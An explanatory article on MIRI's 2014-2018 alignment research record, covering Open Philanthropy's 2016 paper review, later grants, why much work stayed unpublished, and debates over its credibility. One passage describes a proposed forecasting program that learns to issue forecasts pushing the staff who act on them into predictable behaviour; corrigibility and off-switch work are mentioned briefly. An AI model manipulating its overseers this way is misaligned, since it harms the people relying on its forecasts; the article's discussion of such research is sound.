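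The other outside reviewer was "not extremely impressed" but said others might feel differently. This reviewer had hoped for natural examples in which the new algorithm gives sensible probabilities and earlier ones don't. Soares conceded that the paper should have included some, and supplied one. The standard axioms of arithmetic include infinitely many axioms of induction. Some earlier methods treat these as independent, so the probability that all of them are true is zero, and a reasoner can't condition on a statement it gives probability zero. The new algorithm avoids this problem.

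Soares's answer on running time shows how differently the two sides approached the problem. The existing ideal theories of inductive reasoning describe methods that no computer could carry out, even with unlimited time. Soares was starting from those theories, so to him a doubly exponential running time mostly meant that the method was computable, which was progress. A computer scientist starting from algorithms that people use would naturally see it as hopeless.

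The published adviser thought the paper better written than the average paper they read, but doubted that it addressed safety at all. A guarantee that a system will eventually spot certain patterns concerns how capable it will become. The system could still be certain of something it hasn't proved, as long as it would correct itself given more time. As an example of better research, the adviser cited a variant of Q-learning that corrects the method's tendency to overestimate how good its options are and also improved the performance of modern systems. The adviser put *Inductive Coherence* between "no special claim to relevance" and "less promising than usual", but added that they might well have misjudged it.

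### "Asymptotic Convergence" and the unpublished results

*Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* got the worst reviews. It is about a forecaster who predicts a long series of outcomes and learns each one after a delay that may grow without limit, as happens when the outcomes are the results of ever longer computations. The forecaster can consult a set of "experts", which are prediction rules. The usual aim is to do almost as well as whichever expert turns out best.

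Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor show that this is impossible if the delays are unbounded. One outside reviewer considered this result trivial, because a forecaster at step T has seen only around log T answers if the nth answer arrives about exp(n) steps late. The researchers then assume that one of the experts is Bayes-optimal, meaning that nobody could predict better from the same observations, and prove that their algorithm's predictions eventually become as good as that expert's.

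The same reviewer found gaps in the proof of Lemma 7, on which the main theorem depends. The proof used a bound on the probability of passing a threshold fixed in advance, but applied it to a random threshold. (A die has a one in three chance of showing at least 5, but it is certain to show at least whatever number it shows.) The proof also seemed to assume, without justification, that certain quantities carried no information about outcomes not yet seen, and that they formed a Markov chain, in which each step depends only on the one before. The reviewer concluded that the paper hadn't established its results, but suspected that considerable effort would fix them.

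Soares admitted that the proof was "a bit lax". Taylor wrote a note confirming the independence and the Markov property, and MIRI added it to the arXiv version. Soares's reply doesn't mention the random threshold, for which the reviewer had already suggested a fix. On the published evidence, the theorem was probably true but the preprint's proof was incomplete, a kind of fault that refereeing is meant to catch.

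The two outside reviewers agreed that the paper added little, but they disagreed on most other points. The first listed ten related works and pointed out that a 2013 result already covered unbounded delays, while the second knew of no earlier work on unbounded delays and thought the setting pretty novel. The first thought a postdoc or junior professor with the right background could find the results in a couple of weeks and would need another month or two to write out a correct proof. The second thought any competent graduate student could derive them in a day or two. The first estimate seems more credible because that reviewer had evidently worked through the proof and knew the literature in detail.

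That reviewer also asked why the paper ignored the standard method, which weights each expert by its record so far. Soares answered that the paper contains a case designed to make that method fail. The outcomes come in longer and longer runs, and a single coin toss decides every outcome in a run. After a long run of heads, the expert who always says heads has an excellent record, so the standard method gives that expert a heavy weight in the next run, even though a fresh toss decides it. This was a fair answer, but he had no such answer to the reviewer's complaint that it was nearly self-defeating to assume unlimited computing power in a problem that exists only because computing power is limited.

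The published adviser thought logical uncertainty was a worthwhile subject for someone to explore, but did not think this paper made much progress on it. In the adviser's view, the paper essentially assumed that a predictor that does well on short computations will also do well on long ones.

Open Philanthropy described the reviews of Kosoy's draft as very mixed and did not publish them because the work was unfinished. Logical induction had no outside review. MIRI thought it more impressive than its earlier work, and Open Philanthropy reserved judgement until it could read a paper.

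### One to three years of an unsupervised student

Open Philanthropy summed up the reviewed work as technically nontrivial but unimpressive, with the HOL paper as a notable exception. When it asked its advisers how much output the papers represented overall, they said, by its account, that it was about what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. They thought a supervised student would get substantially more done in that time.

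This is the most quoted finding of the review, but it is Open Philanthropy's summary of one conversation with its four advisers, and the outside reviewers didn't make the comparison. It covers only the papers under review, not all of MIRI's work on its agendas. Counting the rest would raise the total, though perhaps not by much, since MIRI had chosen these papers as among its best. The four written papers had seven authors between them. MIRI's budget for the 18 months was around $2.5 million, and one student's output is a poor return on that even on generous assumptions.

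The word "unsupervised" is the most informative part, because a supervisor usually catches the weaknesses the preprints had, such as missed literature, home-made notation, thin motivation and loose steps in a proof. Soares said the notation was odd because the authors came from outside the field. The HOL paper had none of these faults. One of its authors, Kumar, was a major contributor to HOL and had written some of the earlier work the paper built on.

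### Soares's predictions

Just before the papers went out to the outside reviewers, Beckstead asked Soares to forecast the reviews. Soares gave percentages for "bad", "meh" and "good", but said he hadn't thought too hard about them. The reviewers did not use these grades, so the outcomes below are inferred from their comments.

| Paper | Outside reviews: forecast (bad / meh / good) | Outcome | Importance for AI risk: forecast (bad / meh / good) | Outcome in the public internal reviews |
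|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* | 25 / 65 / 10 | Good | 55 / 30 / 15 | One typical, one less promising than usual |
| *Inductive Coherence* | 20 / 60 / 20 | Meh from both | 45 / 35 / 20 | Average to below average |
| *Asymptotic Convergence* | 35 / 57 / 8 | Bad from both | Similar to *Inductive Coherence* | Average to below average |
| *Optimal Predictors* | 40 / 35 / 25 | Very mixed | Similar to *Inductive Coherence* | Not published |

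MIRI (2016) said the reviews were mostly in line with these predictions. That is true of their general tone, but less true of the probabilities Soares assigned. He gave the outcomes for the first three papers probabilities of 10, 60 and 35 per cent, which multiply to about 2 per cent. An uninformed guess that gave each of the three grades an equal chance would have scored nearly 4 per cent. The HOL paper lowered his score the most. He expected most reviewers not to understand it and a few to object that Gödel had proved it impossible.

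His prediction about errors was also wrong. He wrote that he would be quite surprised if anyone called the result in *Asymptotic Convergence* incorrect, or if reviewers found serious technical flaws in any of the papers. The reviewer who examined Lemma 7 said that the proof failed to establish the theorem, though not that the theorem was false.

His written comments were more accurate than his percentages. He predicted that reviewers of *Inductive Coherence* would find it well written and correct, but wouldn't see why the problem mattered or whether the mathematics was hard, which closely matches the reviews. He also foresaw that people would accuse *Asymptotic Convergence* of ignoring the usual simplifications. He based his predictions partly on earlier peer reviews, which he said he had forwarded to Beckstead, and expected the new ones to be "similar to the IJCAI reviews". MIRI had apparently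 submitted some of this work to IJCAI, where the reviewers were not impressed either.

MIRI also told Open Philanthropy in advance that, whether or not it had made substantial progress, reviewers were unlikely to be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for. If that were right, a funder could learn almost nothing from bad reviews. The HOL review is evidence against MIRI's claim, because an outsider with the right expertise recognised the paper as good work without talking to MIRI and with the AI motivation mostly left out.

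### Were the papers a fair test?

Soares had expected the list to include the paper solving the grain of truth problem, which UAI accepted that spring. He counted the two April preprints as one result, which left room for it in the top five, but Open Philanthropy counted them separately, which filled the list. Soares put the paper's chance of a good outside review at 40 per cent or more, his highest estimate, and including it would probably have improved the average review. But the paper builds on reflective oracles, which Christiano had helped to develop, and Open Philanthropy was trying to avoid that kind of overlap. One more well-received paper would also have done little to change the advisers' view of what the research was for.

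Another drawback of splitting the preprints was that most reviewers judged only one of the two methods. Soares agreed with reviewers that neither preprint was compelling alone, but he was interested in how hard the methods were to combine. The adviser who read *Inductive Coherence* did notice the conflict and thought it perhaps more interesting than the paper itself, but was still "not super optimistic".

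Logical induction grew out of the attempt to reconcile the two methods, so this objection turned out to be a good one. MIRI made the point when it announced the grant, and said that if reviewers had missed the significance of the earlier papers, then either it had explained the work poorly or the significance wasn't clear from the papers alone. But Open Philanthropy had heard about the combined result from Dewey and Christiano. It had no outside opinion on that result, partly because MIRI had asked for confidentiality.

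A more basic complaint is that the review measured the wrong thing. Before it began, Yudkowsky wrote in an email, which Soares later published, that progress in AI safety mostly consists of stating problems clearly enough for people to see that they are open. Techniques that could work in a real system would probably have simple cores, he wrote, and a reviewer who hadn't struggled with the problem for years would think "Oh I could have thought of that." He added that when MIRI's mathematics looked hard, it was usually because MIRI was still confused. By this standard, a result isn't worse because a graduate student could reproduce it in two days. But unimportant ideas are often simple too, so simplicity alone doesn't distinguish them from important ones.

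Owen Cotton-Barratt's *Why I'm donating to MIRI this year* (2016) made a milder version of the case. He called the graduate student comparison "bemusingly unfair". He saw real value in framing a problem technically for the first time, after which solving it may not be hard, and wondered whether the review had looked mainly at solutions. He also thought it easier to make quick progress in an established field, under a supervisor who knows it, than to lay the foundations of a new one. He knew Oxford's mathematics PhD students and found it plausible that MIRI's output matched that of the most talented of them, a higher standard than Open Philanthropy's wording suggested.

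Steinhardt, who had been one of the reviewers, replied to him in the comments that he and others cared a lot about theory-building. He cited the outside reviews as evidence. The first reviewer of *Inductive Coherence* had asked why its properties were the right ones to study, and the reviewer who found the gaps in *Asymptotic Convergence* had asked whether its setting was a good model of the question MIRI cared about. Both questions were about the framing rather than the difficulty of the proofs. Steinhardt added that nobody can judge a definition apart from the theory people can build on it.

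Cotton-Barratt conceded that the review had been significantly concerned with theory-building. He had first read those comments as complaints about unclear writing, but now saw that the two concerns overlapped. He said the remaining difference was how to interpret MIRI's trouble explaining why its work was valuable. He was inclined to give MIRI the benefit of the doubt, while Open Philanthropy suspected that there might not be much to explain. Steinhardt makes the stronger case about what the reviewers did, since their questions about motivation appear in the reviews. That doesn't settle whether the framings would prove useful, which no reviewer could have known in 2016.

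### Relevance to AI safety

Open Philanthropy weighed the importance of MIRI's research agenda as heavily as the quality of its papers. Its advisers generally did not believe that solving MIRI's research problems was crucial to reducing the risks, though some thought it could help. They agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Christiano, who had thought about these questions longest, tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI.

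Soares thought most of the disagreement came from two beliefs that had little to do with the papers. He was more pessimistic about aligning very capable AI without a principled understanding of how it reasons. He also thought basic research had a better chance of changing what kind of advanced AI people build first. He argued that choosing an action well amounts to searching for one that scores highly on a function that takes an action and returns how good the world would then be. Nobody can compute this function exactly, so an agent has to estimate it, and he thought a theory of such estimates was missing.

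### The first grant

Open Philanthropy had considered giving $1.5 million a year for two years, enough for MIRI to hire four to six more researchers. It decided against this because of the review but still gave $500,000, MIRI's largest grant up to then. Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates the award to August 2016.

Open Philanthropy made a grant mostly for reasons other than the papers. It was unsure of its own assessment, and thought few other funders would support MIRI if the work proved valuable. It credited MIRI with describing the alignment problem in depth as early as 2001, when hardly anyone else did. It also hoped for better results from the new machine learning agenda, and wanted to compensate MIRI's senior staff for the time they had spent on the review. The grant was similar in size to those it expected to give strong academic researchers in the area,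 but Open Philanthropy said it did not value MIRI's research alone that highly.

Open Philanthropy also thought that MIRI's idiosyncratic and undiplomatic communication had often made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of alignment, or reluctant to work on it for fear of being associated with MIRI. It expected to renew the grant after one year, but to renew it after two it would probably need a stronger and more easily assessed case for the research, impressive machine learning results, or some other new contribution.

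MIRI linked to the reviews in the post announcing the grant and described them as "generally negative". It called the criticisms reasonable and said it either agreed with them or would need a longer conversation to resolve the disagreement.

### Dewey's doubts

Dewey published his own assessment in 2017. He thought the best argument for highly reliable agent design was the general point that people who build a very powerful AI system without a satisfying account of how it should reason will make many mistakes, and that even small ones could be disastrous. He agreed with much of this and with the view that existing theories such as AIXI are unsatisfactory, but he doubted that MIRI's kind of theory would supply what was missing.

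His main reason was that he knew of no complete, axiomatic description of an ideal reasoner that had helped anyone design or fix a real AI system, although two accomplished machine learning researchers had told him that AIXI was a useful inspiration. He also expected that more AI researchers would support the work if it were very promising. For these reasons, he gave it about a 20 per cent chance of significantly helping people build aligned AI if it reached maturity and nobody did much other alignment research. He thought other approaches were more promising, especially training systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. Allowing for those, he put the chance at about 10 per cent.

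Dewey considered whether the bad reviews might reflect MIRI's position outside academia. He accepted that explanation for decision theory. He was fairly sure that MIRI had made a significant advance there, mostly because a few philosophers who had examined the work seriously thought so, and he blamed social dynamics and poor communication for its small following. For the rest of the agenda, he knew of no comparable group of AI researchers who had studied the work and been convinced. The 2016 reviewers had also summarised the papers accurately and praised the HOL paper, which he would not expect from reviewers who were simply prejudiced. His reading is sensible, but it relies heavily on the four advisers, whose opinion he called probably the biggest single piece of evidence on the point.

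Soares replied that small early decisions can do lasting harm. His example was a choice from the early 1970s about how the C programming language marks the end of a piece of text, which was still causing security holes decades later. He expected basic theory to help with many kinds of failure at once, as probability theory does in machine learning, so he thought it was a mistake to look for one particular disaster that each result would prevent.

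Dewey still thought MIRI's research was worth some money, because he gave it a 10 per cent chance of helping significantly and hardly anyone else would fund it. He thought MIRI was already about the right size to show whether the approach had promise, and was ambivalent about paying for it to grow.

### The 2017 renewal

In October 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, or $1.25 million a year. The annual amount was two and a half times the first grant and close to the $1.5 million Open Philanthropy had rejected a year earlier. Open Philanthropy now aimed to provide about half of MIRI's budget.

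Open Philanthropy said that the main reason was one very positive review of logical induction by a machine learning researcher, whom it did not name. The researcher was interested in AI safety, was rated as outstanding by at least one of Open Philanthropy's close advisers, and was generally regarded as outstanding in the machine learning community. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone who met all three conditions to a similar degree and was as excited about MIRI's technical work. Critics of MIRI could easily be discounted for not caring about the problem, and admirers for not being leading researchers, and the conditions addressed both objections.

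The review was important partly because it filled the largest gap in the 2016 exercise, which had no outside opinion on MIRI's strongest result. But it was a single opinion, and Open Philanthropy had been looking for a favourable one for some time. A funder that keeps asking good researchers about an unusual project will eventually find one who likes it. Outsiders also could not check how the reviewer reached the verdict, because Open Philanthropy did not have permission to share the reasoning. It had published five outside reviews in 2016, so the evidence behind the smaller grant is much easier to examine than that behind the larger one.

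Open Philanthropy said that it wouldn't normally make such a grant to any lab on the basis of the review alone, and that its advisers' arguments on balance still left it sceptical of the research. But it now saw a more robust case that MIRI's work had a "nontrivial chance" of proving extremely valuable, given how different it was from other safety research. A funder can reasonably pay for a small chance of a large benefit, so the size of such a grant is poor evidence of what the funder thinks of the work in general.

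The other change, unrelated to MIRI's papers, was that Open Philanthropy worried less that a large grant would look like a strong endorsement. In 2016 it had made few grants in AI safety, but by late 2017 it had made several more. It later gave MIRI another $2,652,500 over two years, and said then that it saw the basic pros and cons of supporting MIRI much as it had before.

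## Why most of the work stayed informal

Most of what MIRI's researchers worked out between 2014 and 2017 was never peer-reviewed. About half the papers on MIRI's list stayed informal, and a much larger body of work existed only in forum posts and conversations. MIRI's staff gave several reasons for this at the time, and their critics gave others.

### The informal channels

Technical reports were the most finished of MIRI's informal publications, while forum posts presented ideas at an earlier stage. MIRI's decision theory in particular developed on LessWrong and in a closed email group. Patrick LaVictoire explained in *Welcome, new contributors!* (2015) that MIRI wanted a place for mathematical collaboration that newcomers could find and join. LessWrong covered too many other subjects, and academics whom MIRI's circle sent there wondered why people were discussing cryonics and Harry Potter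 on the same site as decision theory.

The result was the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum, which opened in two stages. Timelines Wiki dates its launch to 4 November 2014. At first, anyone could read the forum but only invited people could post or comment, as Benya Fallenstein explained in the first post, *Welcome!* (2014). MIRI opened it to outside contributors in March 2015, and *Introducing Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum* (2015) announced the public launch on 18 March.

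LaVictoire's rules for the forum excluded general advances in machine learning and general mathematical logic unless someone applied them directly to MIRI's problems. This kept discussion focused but gave ordinary logicians and machine learning researchers little reason to visit.

MIRI also ran its own workshops, which were small research meetings, unlike the AAAI workshops where people presented papers. Between May and August 2015 it held six introductory workshops: three on decision theory, two on logical uncertainty and one on reflection. Its blog announced new work and sometimes gave the main point. For instance, the post on the two preprints of April 2016 explained how they fitted together.

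### Two ideas from the forum's first weeks

Fallenstein's welcome post gives an early reason for the backlog of unwritten results. It was hard to motivate a result and supply enough context for a stand-alone report, though the mathematics itself was not especially hard to write up. Forum readers already knew the context. Fallenstein promised posts on four topics within two weeks, and two of these topics had quite different outcomes.

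One idea was a way for ideal reasoners to think about a world that contains other reasoners like them, using mixed strategies and Nash equilibria to avoid the usual contradictions. The first post on it was titled "Topological truth predicates", and it is recognisably the idea behind reflective oracles. By late March 2015 Jessica Taylor had written a digest of the forum's work on the subject. The idea appeared at UAI in the grain of truth paper about a year and a half after the first post. By then it had changed from a point about truth in logic into an answer to a question that game theorists had been asking since 1993.

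The other idea was about systems that only make predictions. Suppose a company rewards a forecasting program for accuracy, and the staff read its forecasts and act on them. The program then does better with forecasts that push the staff into predictable behaviour, even if this is bad for the company. Fallenstein proposed a predictor without that incentive in the post "Predictors that don't try to manipulate you(?)". MIRI listed it among eight interesting posts when it launched the forum publicly. It doesn't seem to have become a paper. Fallenstein had warned that it had known problems and probably some unknown ones, and unlike reflective oracles, it didn't answer an established academic question.

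A third topic on the list was a theorem about decision problems that are "fair" in a precise sense. Every decision theory fails on some fair problem, but a version of MIRI's theory that searches for proofs succeeds on any provably fair problem if it can search long enough. Schwarz, refereeing *Functional Decision Theory*, later objected that he could find no definition of fairness that the theory's rivals would accept. The forum's definition might not have satisfied him either, but a philosophy referee had little reason to look there.

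### Choosing not to publish

MIRI's most direct explanation was that it had chosen not to chase publications. In October 2016 Gregory Lewis commented on MIRI's fundraising post on the Effective Altruism Forum, asking how it expected to do at publishing and at gaining citations and esteem from academics. Rob Bensinger, MIRI's research communications manager, replied that a nonprofit can do work that suits neither industry's need for profit nor a university's pressure to publish, so it would make no sense for MIRI to start "reinventing a publish-or-perish incentive for ourselves from scratch". If MIRI wanted that incentive, he wrote, it would be better off at a university.

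Bensinger distinguished results that were useful as research from results that were useful for building relationships with academics. He thought logical induction was both. He considered Kosoy's draft *Optimal Predictors* useful research but not much good for outreach, though he thought MIRI might revise it for publication at some point. These judgments turned out to be a poor guide to journal publication. Kosoy's article on probability estimates for hard computations, which has almost the same subtitle as the draft, is one of the three articles on agenda topics that journals accepted. The full paper on logical induction is still a preprint.

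MIRI was ambivalent about journals before its research programme began. In 2011 Luke Muehlhauser wrote *How SIAI could publish in mainstream cognitive science journals*, using the institute's old initials. He noted that it had no publications in established peer-reviewed journals, and that this had let its researchers work faster because they didn't have to read hundreds of mostly useless papers. Soon afterwards he listed the arguments against publishing in them in *Reasons for SIAI to not publish in mainstream journals* (2011). Journal articles took a lot of time, money and expertise, he wrote, although he gave no figures. He added that journals disliked novelty, that articles on websites seemed to have had more influence than journal articles, and that it was easier to work with academics who had already met the requirements for journal publication.

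By June 2012, when he was running the institute, Muehlhauser agreed with neither post. In a LessWrong discussion he said that papers reach busy people who use peer review as a filter, and that writing them forces an author to be clear and to connect with the existing literature. But he did not think research happened in papers. He had just spent three hours talking with Yudkowsky, Christiano and Anna Salamon, and thought they had covered more ground than a 20-page paper could, because they shared so much unwritten background. He also said the institute would not bother with a journal that wanted 30 hours of revisions the institute didn't think improved the paper, a "no" that is harder for an academic whose career depends on the journal.

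MIRI's plans for 2016 and 2017 fit this attitude. Soares had set a theoretical benchmark, which was to develop a version of AIXI that is part of the world it reasons about by 2020. MIRI would expand academic outreach, among other activities, if its fundraiser reached $1 million or more. The fundraiser brought in $589,248, and later gifts only brought the total to the basic target of $750,000.

MIRI also wanted publications, so choice is only part of the explanation. In the same reply, Bensinger wrote that MIRI "definitely" planned to publish more results in top venues like UAI, but its list has no UAI paper for 2017. Soares also described most of MIRI's work as an attempt to seed the field with ideas that would inspire more AI research. That required reaching people in the field, as *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* did.

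### Problems that fitted no field

In his reply to Open Philanthropy's reviewers, Soares also said that MIRI existed partly because its problems were "often an awkward fit for academia". MIRI expected to contribute more by working on questions that didn't suit the established methods of computer science. He described its best results as "low-hanging fruit on strange branches", and MIRI hoped that some deep problems were not especially hard, only badly matched to the usual ways of thinking.

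When MIRI (2016) answered questions on the Effective Altruism Forum that October, Taylor said that most AI researchers ask how to build a practical system that achieves some outcome. MIRI's researchers asked how they would achieve the outcome if they already had some capability, such as unlimited computing power or extremely powerful machine learning. They therefore cared less about whether anyone could run the method. The *2018 AI Safety Literature Review* (2018), written for donors, similarly described MIRI's mathematics as "unlikely to be produced by academics".

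Soares gave examples of the strange branches, and it is possible to check what happened to each.

| Unusual approach | What MIRI used it for | Refereed versions |
|---|---|---|
| Löb's theorem in game theory | Cooperation between programs in the prisoner's dilemma | AAAI workshop, 2014; *The Journal of Symbolic Logic*, 2019 |
| Reflective oracles in game theory | The grain of truth problem | LORI, 2015; UAI, 2016 |
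| Causal graphs for links that aren't causal | A decision rule meant to beat both CDT and EDT | AGI, 2015 |
| Two incompatible treatments of logical uncertainty | Logical induction | TARK, 2017 (short account) |

All four passed some form of review, so an awkward fit did not keep MIRI's best ideas out of print, but it did affect what the published versions included. Most were short or answered a question that the venue's readers already had. The false starts and the reasons for caring about the problem mostly stayed on the forum or in technical reports.

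### Ideas that look obvious

Yudkowsky had a more radical reason for not worrying about referees. Before the 2016 reviews, he had written that the most useful ideas would look obvious to them. His main example was utility indifference, Armstrong's proposal for agents with an off switch. Yudkowsky wrote that Armstrong's original version "completely failed to work" but was still a big advance on joking that holding the switch might be dangerous.

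Yudkowsky thought such work had to go through several stages. People first have to see that there is an open problem, then solve it for an agent with unlimited computing power, and much later make the solution work with real machine learning. He thought much of the benefit would come early, because a graduate student who has learned about Armstrong's failed idea knows what needs fixing, and none of that requires impressive mathematics.

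Soares described the origins of logical induction in much the same terms. The proof in *Asymptotic Convergence* had taken less than a week, but he was impressed by the thinking Scott Garrabrant had done beforehand. Garrabrant had seen that AIXI's trouble with reasoning about reasoners like itself was a deep problem, identified two abilities that might fix it, and then noticed that the obvious algorithm for either one ruled out the other ability. Soares thought the reviewers had mostly judged how hard it was to turn these insights into proofs. He accepted that this was reasonable, since it is difficult to tell afterwards how hard an insight was to reach.

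Simple ideas can still be published, however. *Corrigibility* described a problem, reported that nobody had solved it, and was accepted at a workshop. Yudkowsky's own example of a simple core with complicated consequences was Judea Pearl's theory of causal models, which Pearl published in refereed journals and conferences, including UAI. Yudkowsky's view probably does more to explain why MIRI took its bad reviews so calmly than why so many of its papers were never reviewed.

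### Too few writers

Soares's best-known remark about MIRI's unpublished work concerned only its research on pessimistic scenarios, in which advanced AI arrives soon and its builders understand it little better than they understand deep learning. Asked about this research, Soares answered that there was nothing very public yet, and that this was "definitely a place where public output lags behind our private research". The remark is therefore not evidence that MIRI had a large stock of finished but unpublished results.

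He added that technical writing was one of MIRI's main bottlenecks, and other evidence supports this. Malo Bourgon, the chief operating officer, said the same autumn that MIRI was prioritising researchers who could write well and quickly. Muehlhauser had said in 2012 that Yudkowsky found it very difficult to write well-organised pieces with references to other work. In 2018 Soares reported that he had solved the original version of the tiling agents problem, the question of how an agent can trust the successors it builds. He promised a paper "soon. Or, at least, eventually", and said he wasn't putting much time into papers. In its fundraising post that year, MIRI called its recent public results "relatively small" compared with that paper and another unpublished one.

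Some of MIRI's better results had not been written up because it had too few people to do the writing. This was partly a matter of priorities, since MIRI could have spent more of its $1.75 million budget on writing. But people who can write up research mathematics are scarce, and MIRI's explanations needed more background than most.

### What referees turned down

At least one of the 24 informal entries stayed informal because it was rejected. *Functional Decision Theory* remained a preprint after a philosophy journal turned it down. MIRI's staff said in 2016 that they were sending *Logical Induction* to journals, but no journal seems to have accepted it.

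There is much less evidence about IJCAI, one of the main AI conferences. It comes from the email in which Soares predicted the results of Open Philanthropy's review. Under the heading for *Inductive Coherence*, he wrote that he expected the outside reviews to be "similar to the IJCAI reviews". He was predicting mostly lukewarm reports, so IJCAI's were presumably lukewarm too. He did not say which paper IJCAI had reviewed or what it decided.

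*Inductive Coherence* is most likely the paper meant, given where the remark appears. It could also be *The Value Learning Problem*, which was at an IJCAI workshop in 2016. MIRI's list has no paper in IJCAI's main programme for these years, so if MIRI submitted *Inductive Coherence* there, either IJCAI rejected it or MIRI withdrew it.

That makes one certain rejection, one probable failure and one possible failure. There may have been others, because authors rarely publicize their rejections, and Schwarz's account of *Functional Decision Theory* is unusual. But several of the 24 entries were never candidates for a journal, such as the tutorial on Löb's theorem, the annotated bibliography and the abridged *Logical Induction*. For most of the others, including the agenda's supporting papers on logical uncertainty and on how an agent should model its world, there is no sign that MIRI tried a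 refereed venue. On this evidence, more papers stayed informal because MIRI didn't submit them than because referees rejected them.

### Would the papers have passed?

MIRI may have held papers back because they were not good enough. Lewis thought the 2016 reviews were adverse mainly because MIRI was on the wrong track or was not doing much good research, rather than because the reviewers had failed to understand it. A reviewer's discovery of a gap in the main proof of *Asymptotic Convergence* supports his view. But journals and conferences accepted 17 of the 50 entries on MIRI's list, so the criticism doesn't apply to all of its work.

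The authors' training seems to matter more. Three of MIRI's strongest acceptances had a co-author who already knew the field well: Jan Leike on the grain of truth paper, Ramana Kumar on the HOL paper, and Benjamin Levinstein on *Cheating Death in Damascus*. Andrew Critch, whose article appeared in *The Journal of Symbolic Logic*, was a trained mathematician. Papers by MIRI's staff alone mostly went to the smaller AGI conference or stayed informal.

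Soares blamed inexperience in the field for the odd notation in *Asymptotic Convergence*. Muehlhauser had noted a similar gap in 2011, writing that nobody at the institute seemed to have been trained mainly in philosophy. People who haven't learned a field's conventions spend longer on each submission and are more likely to be rejected, so this lack of training probably made it easier for MIRI to keep most of its work informal.

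### Private by default

In November 2018 MIRI stopped publishing much of its research, even informally. Soares's *2018 update* (2018) described new research directions that involved building software to test the researchers' intuitions. One aim was to find new foundations for optimisation that people could understand from the start, as an alternative to gradient descent, the method of repeated small adjustments used to train current AI systems. MIRI would not release the technical details "anytime soon". MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) confirmed that a policy of nondisclosure by default covered its research overall.

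Under nondisclosure by default, MIRI kept results internal unless it decided to release them, but some work was still public. That autumn, Garrabrant and Abram Demski used the blog and two forums to publish *Embedded Agency*, a long explanation of the problems facing an agent that is part of its world. Edward Kmett, a well-known programmer who joined in 2018, and Evan Hubinger, who joined the following year, said their work would remain open.

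The policy can't explain the informal papers of 2014 to 2017, because MIRI had posted those publicly. But some of the thinking behind the policy already existed. Fallenstein had begun a predecessor of the new research around 2015. Salamon, by then a board member, recalled that MIRI had tried "paranoidly" to make sure logical induction wasn't dangerous before releasing it, and had done something similar with timeless decision theory. That concern may be why MIRI asked Open Philanthropy to keep logical induction confidential in 2016.

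Soares also tied the value of publishing to a goal he called deconfusion, which means being able to think about a topic without accidentally talking nonsense. In his view, serious scientists began to worry about AI risk only after its advocates had sorted out their own concepts, and earlier advocacy would have done little good. He compared this to Michael Faraday, who could pass on his intuitions about electromagnetism only through hundreds of pages of notes and diagrams, until James Clerk Maxwell expressed them in a few equations. But the comparison doesn't favour secrecy, because Maxwell was able to build on Faraday's researches by reading them, and Faraday had published them at length in the Royal Society's journal.

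### Publishing alignment research today

Alignment researchers outside MIRI took up its older habit of working on public forums. In October 2018 the LessWrong team launched the AI Alignment Forum with MIRI's help. According to MIRI's *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum* (2018), it would replace the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum and take over its posts, and the old links would still work. The forum began with about 50 to 100 members, mostly researchers at alignment organisations and their collaborators, and others could start by posting on LessWrong. According to the *AI Alignment Forum* entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, the founders might have invested in a conference or journal two decades earlier, but they thought a forum could provide "much faster and more comprehensive forms of peer-review".

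A forum can certainly review work faster than a journal, whose referees may be slow. But the referees have agreed to read the paper, while nobody has to read a forum post, so whether its review is comprehensive depends on who chooses to read it. An early commenter on MIRI's forum advised contributors not to lose heart if nobody seemed to be responding, since mathematical posts take a long time to digest.

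MIRI is no longer the centre of this work. MIRI (2024) announced in its newsletter that it had parted ways with its Agent Foundations team. By September 2026 a team with the same name had joined an organisation called Resolution and announced the move in a forum post, *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*. The team wants to continue the tradition that produced logical induction, reflective oracles, functional decision theory and corrigibility. These include a refereed result, two preprints and a workshop paper, but the team does not distinguish between them in the post. Recent work that builds on MIRI's results has often circulated as preprints too, including the 2025 extension of the grain of truth paper.

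Academic journals can still be unwelcoming to people who do want to publish in them. *Publishing academic papers on transformative AI* (2025), by Jakub Growiec, describes a paper he wrote with Klaus Prettner that interested colleagues but was rejected by editors seven times without being sent to referees. *Futures* told them that the topic was outside its scope. This is only one paper, and it concerns the consequences of advanced AI rather than the mathematics of alignment, but it met the same problem of fit that Soares described nine years earlier.

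Defenders of peer review have made much the same points since 2011. A commenter on Muehlhauser's 2011 post said that detailed criticism from referees makes a good paper much better, and that peer review keeps authors honest about earlier work, which readers from outside the subject can't check. Academics in later discussions added that authors who publish only on a forum get fewer citations and risk losing credit for their ideas. The reviewer who listed ten related works that *Asymptotic Convergence* should have discussed gave feedback that a forum might not have provided.

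*Publish or perish*, a LessWrong post urging alignment researchers to write for academic audiences, suggested that funders could make grants conditional on work that outsiders can assess. A commenter objected that thousands of researchers already work under that condition, and asked what a dozen more would change. The reply was that those thousands are not being paid to study the right problems. Another commenter agreed that getting papers into machine learning conferences had been worthwhile for some people, but doubted that nearly everyone who skipped it was making a mistake.

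## What the record did to MIRI's credibility

MIRI needed the confidence of donors, academics and the laboratories building AI. Most donors could not follow the mathematics, so they relied on other people's opinions and on signs such as where papers appeared. Academics and laboratory researchers could read a preprint as easily as a journal article, if they had a reason to open it.

### Lewis and the $2 million budget

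Gregory Lewis made the fullest public case that MIRI's record did not justify its budget in October 2016, in the same Effective Altruism Forum discussion where Bensinger explained MIRI's attitude to journals. Lewis took two worries from Open Philanthropy's review, that MIRI's research probably wouldn't do much to reduce AI risk and that it was unimpressive. The poor quality worried him more. He wanted people to try a variety of approaches because AI risk is so hard to think about, so he was more tolerant of an odd research direction than of weak results.

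He thought the review's graduate student comparison was harsh, given how MIRI's papers had been picked. But he noticed that Open Philanthropy had justified its $500,000 grant mostly on grounds other than the research, and that it had given much more to others, including $5.5 million for a new AI safety centre at the University of California, Berkeley.

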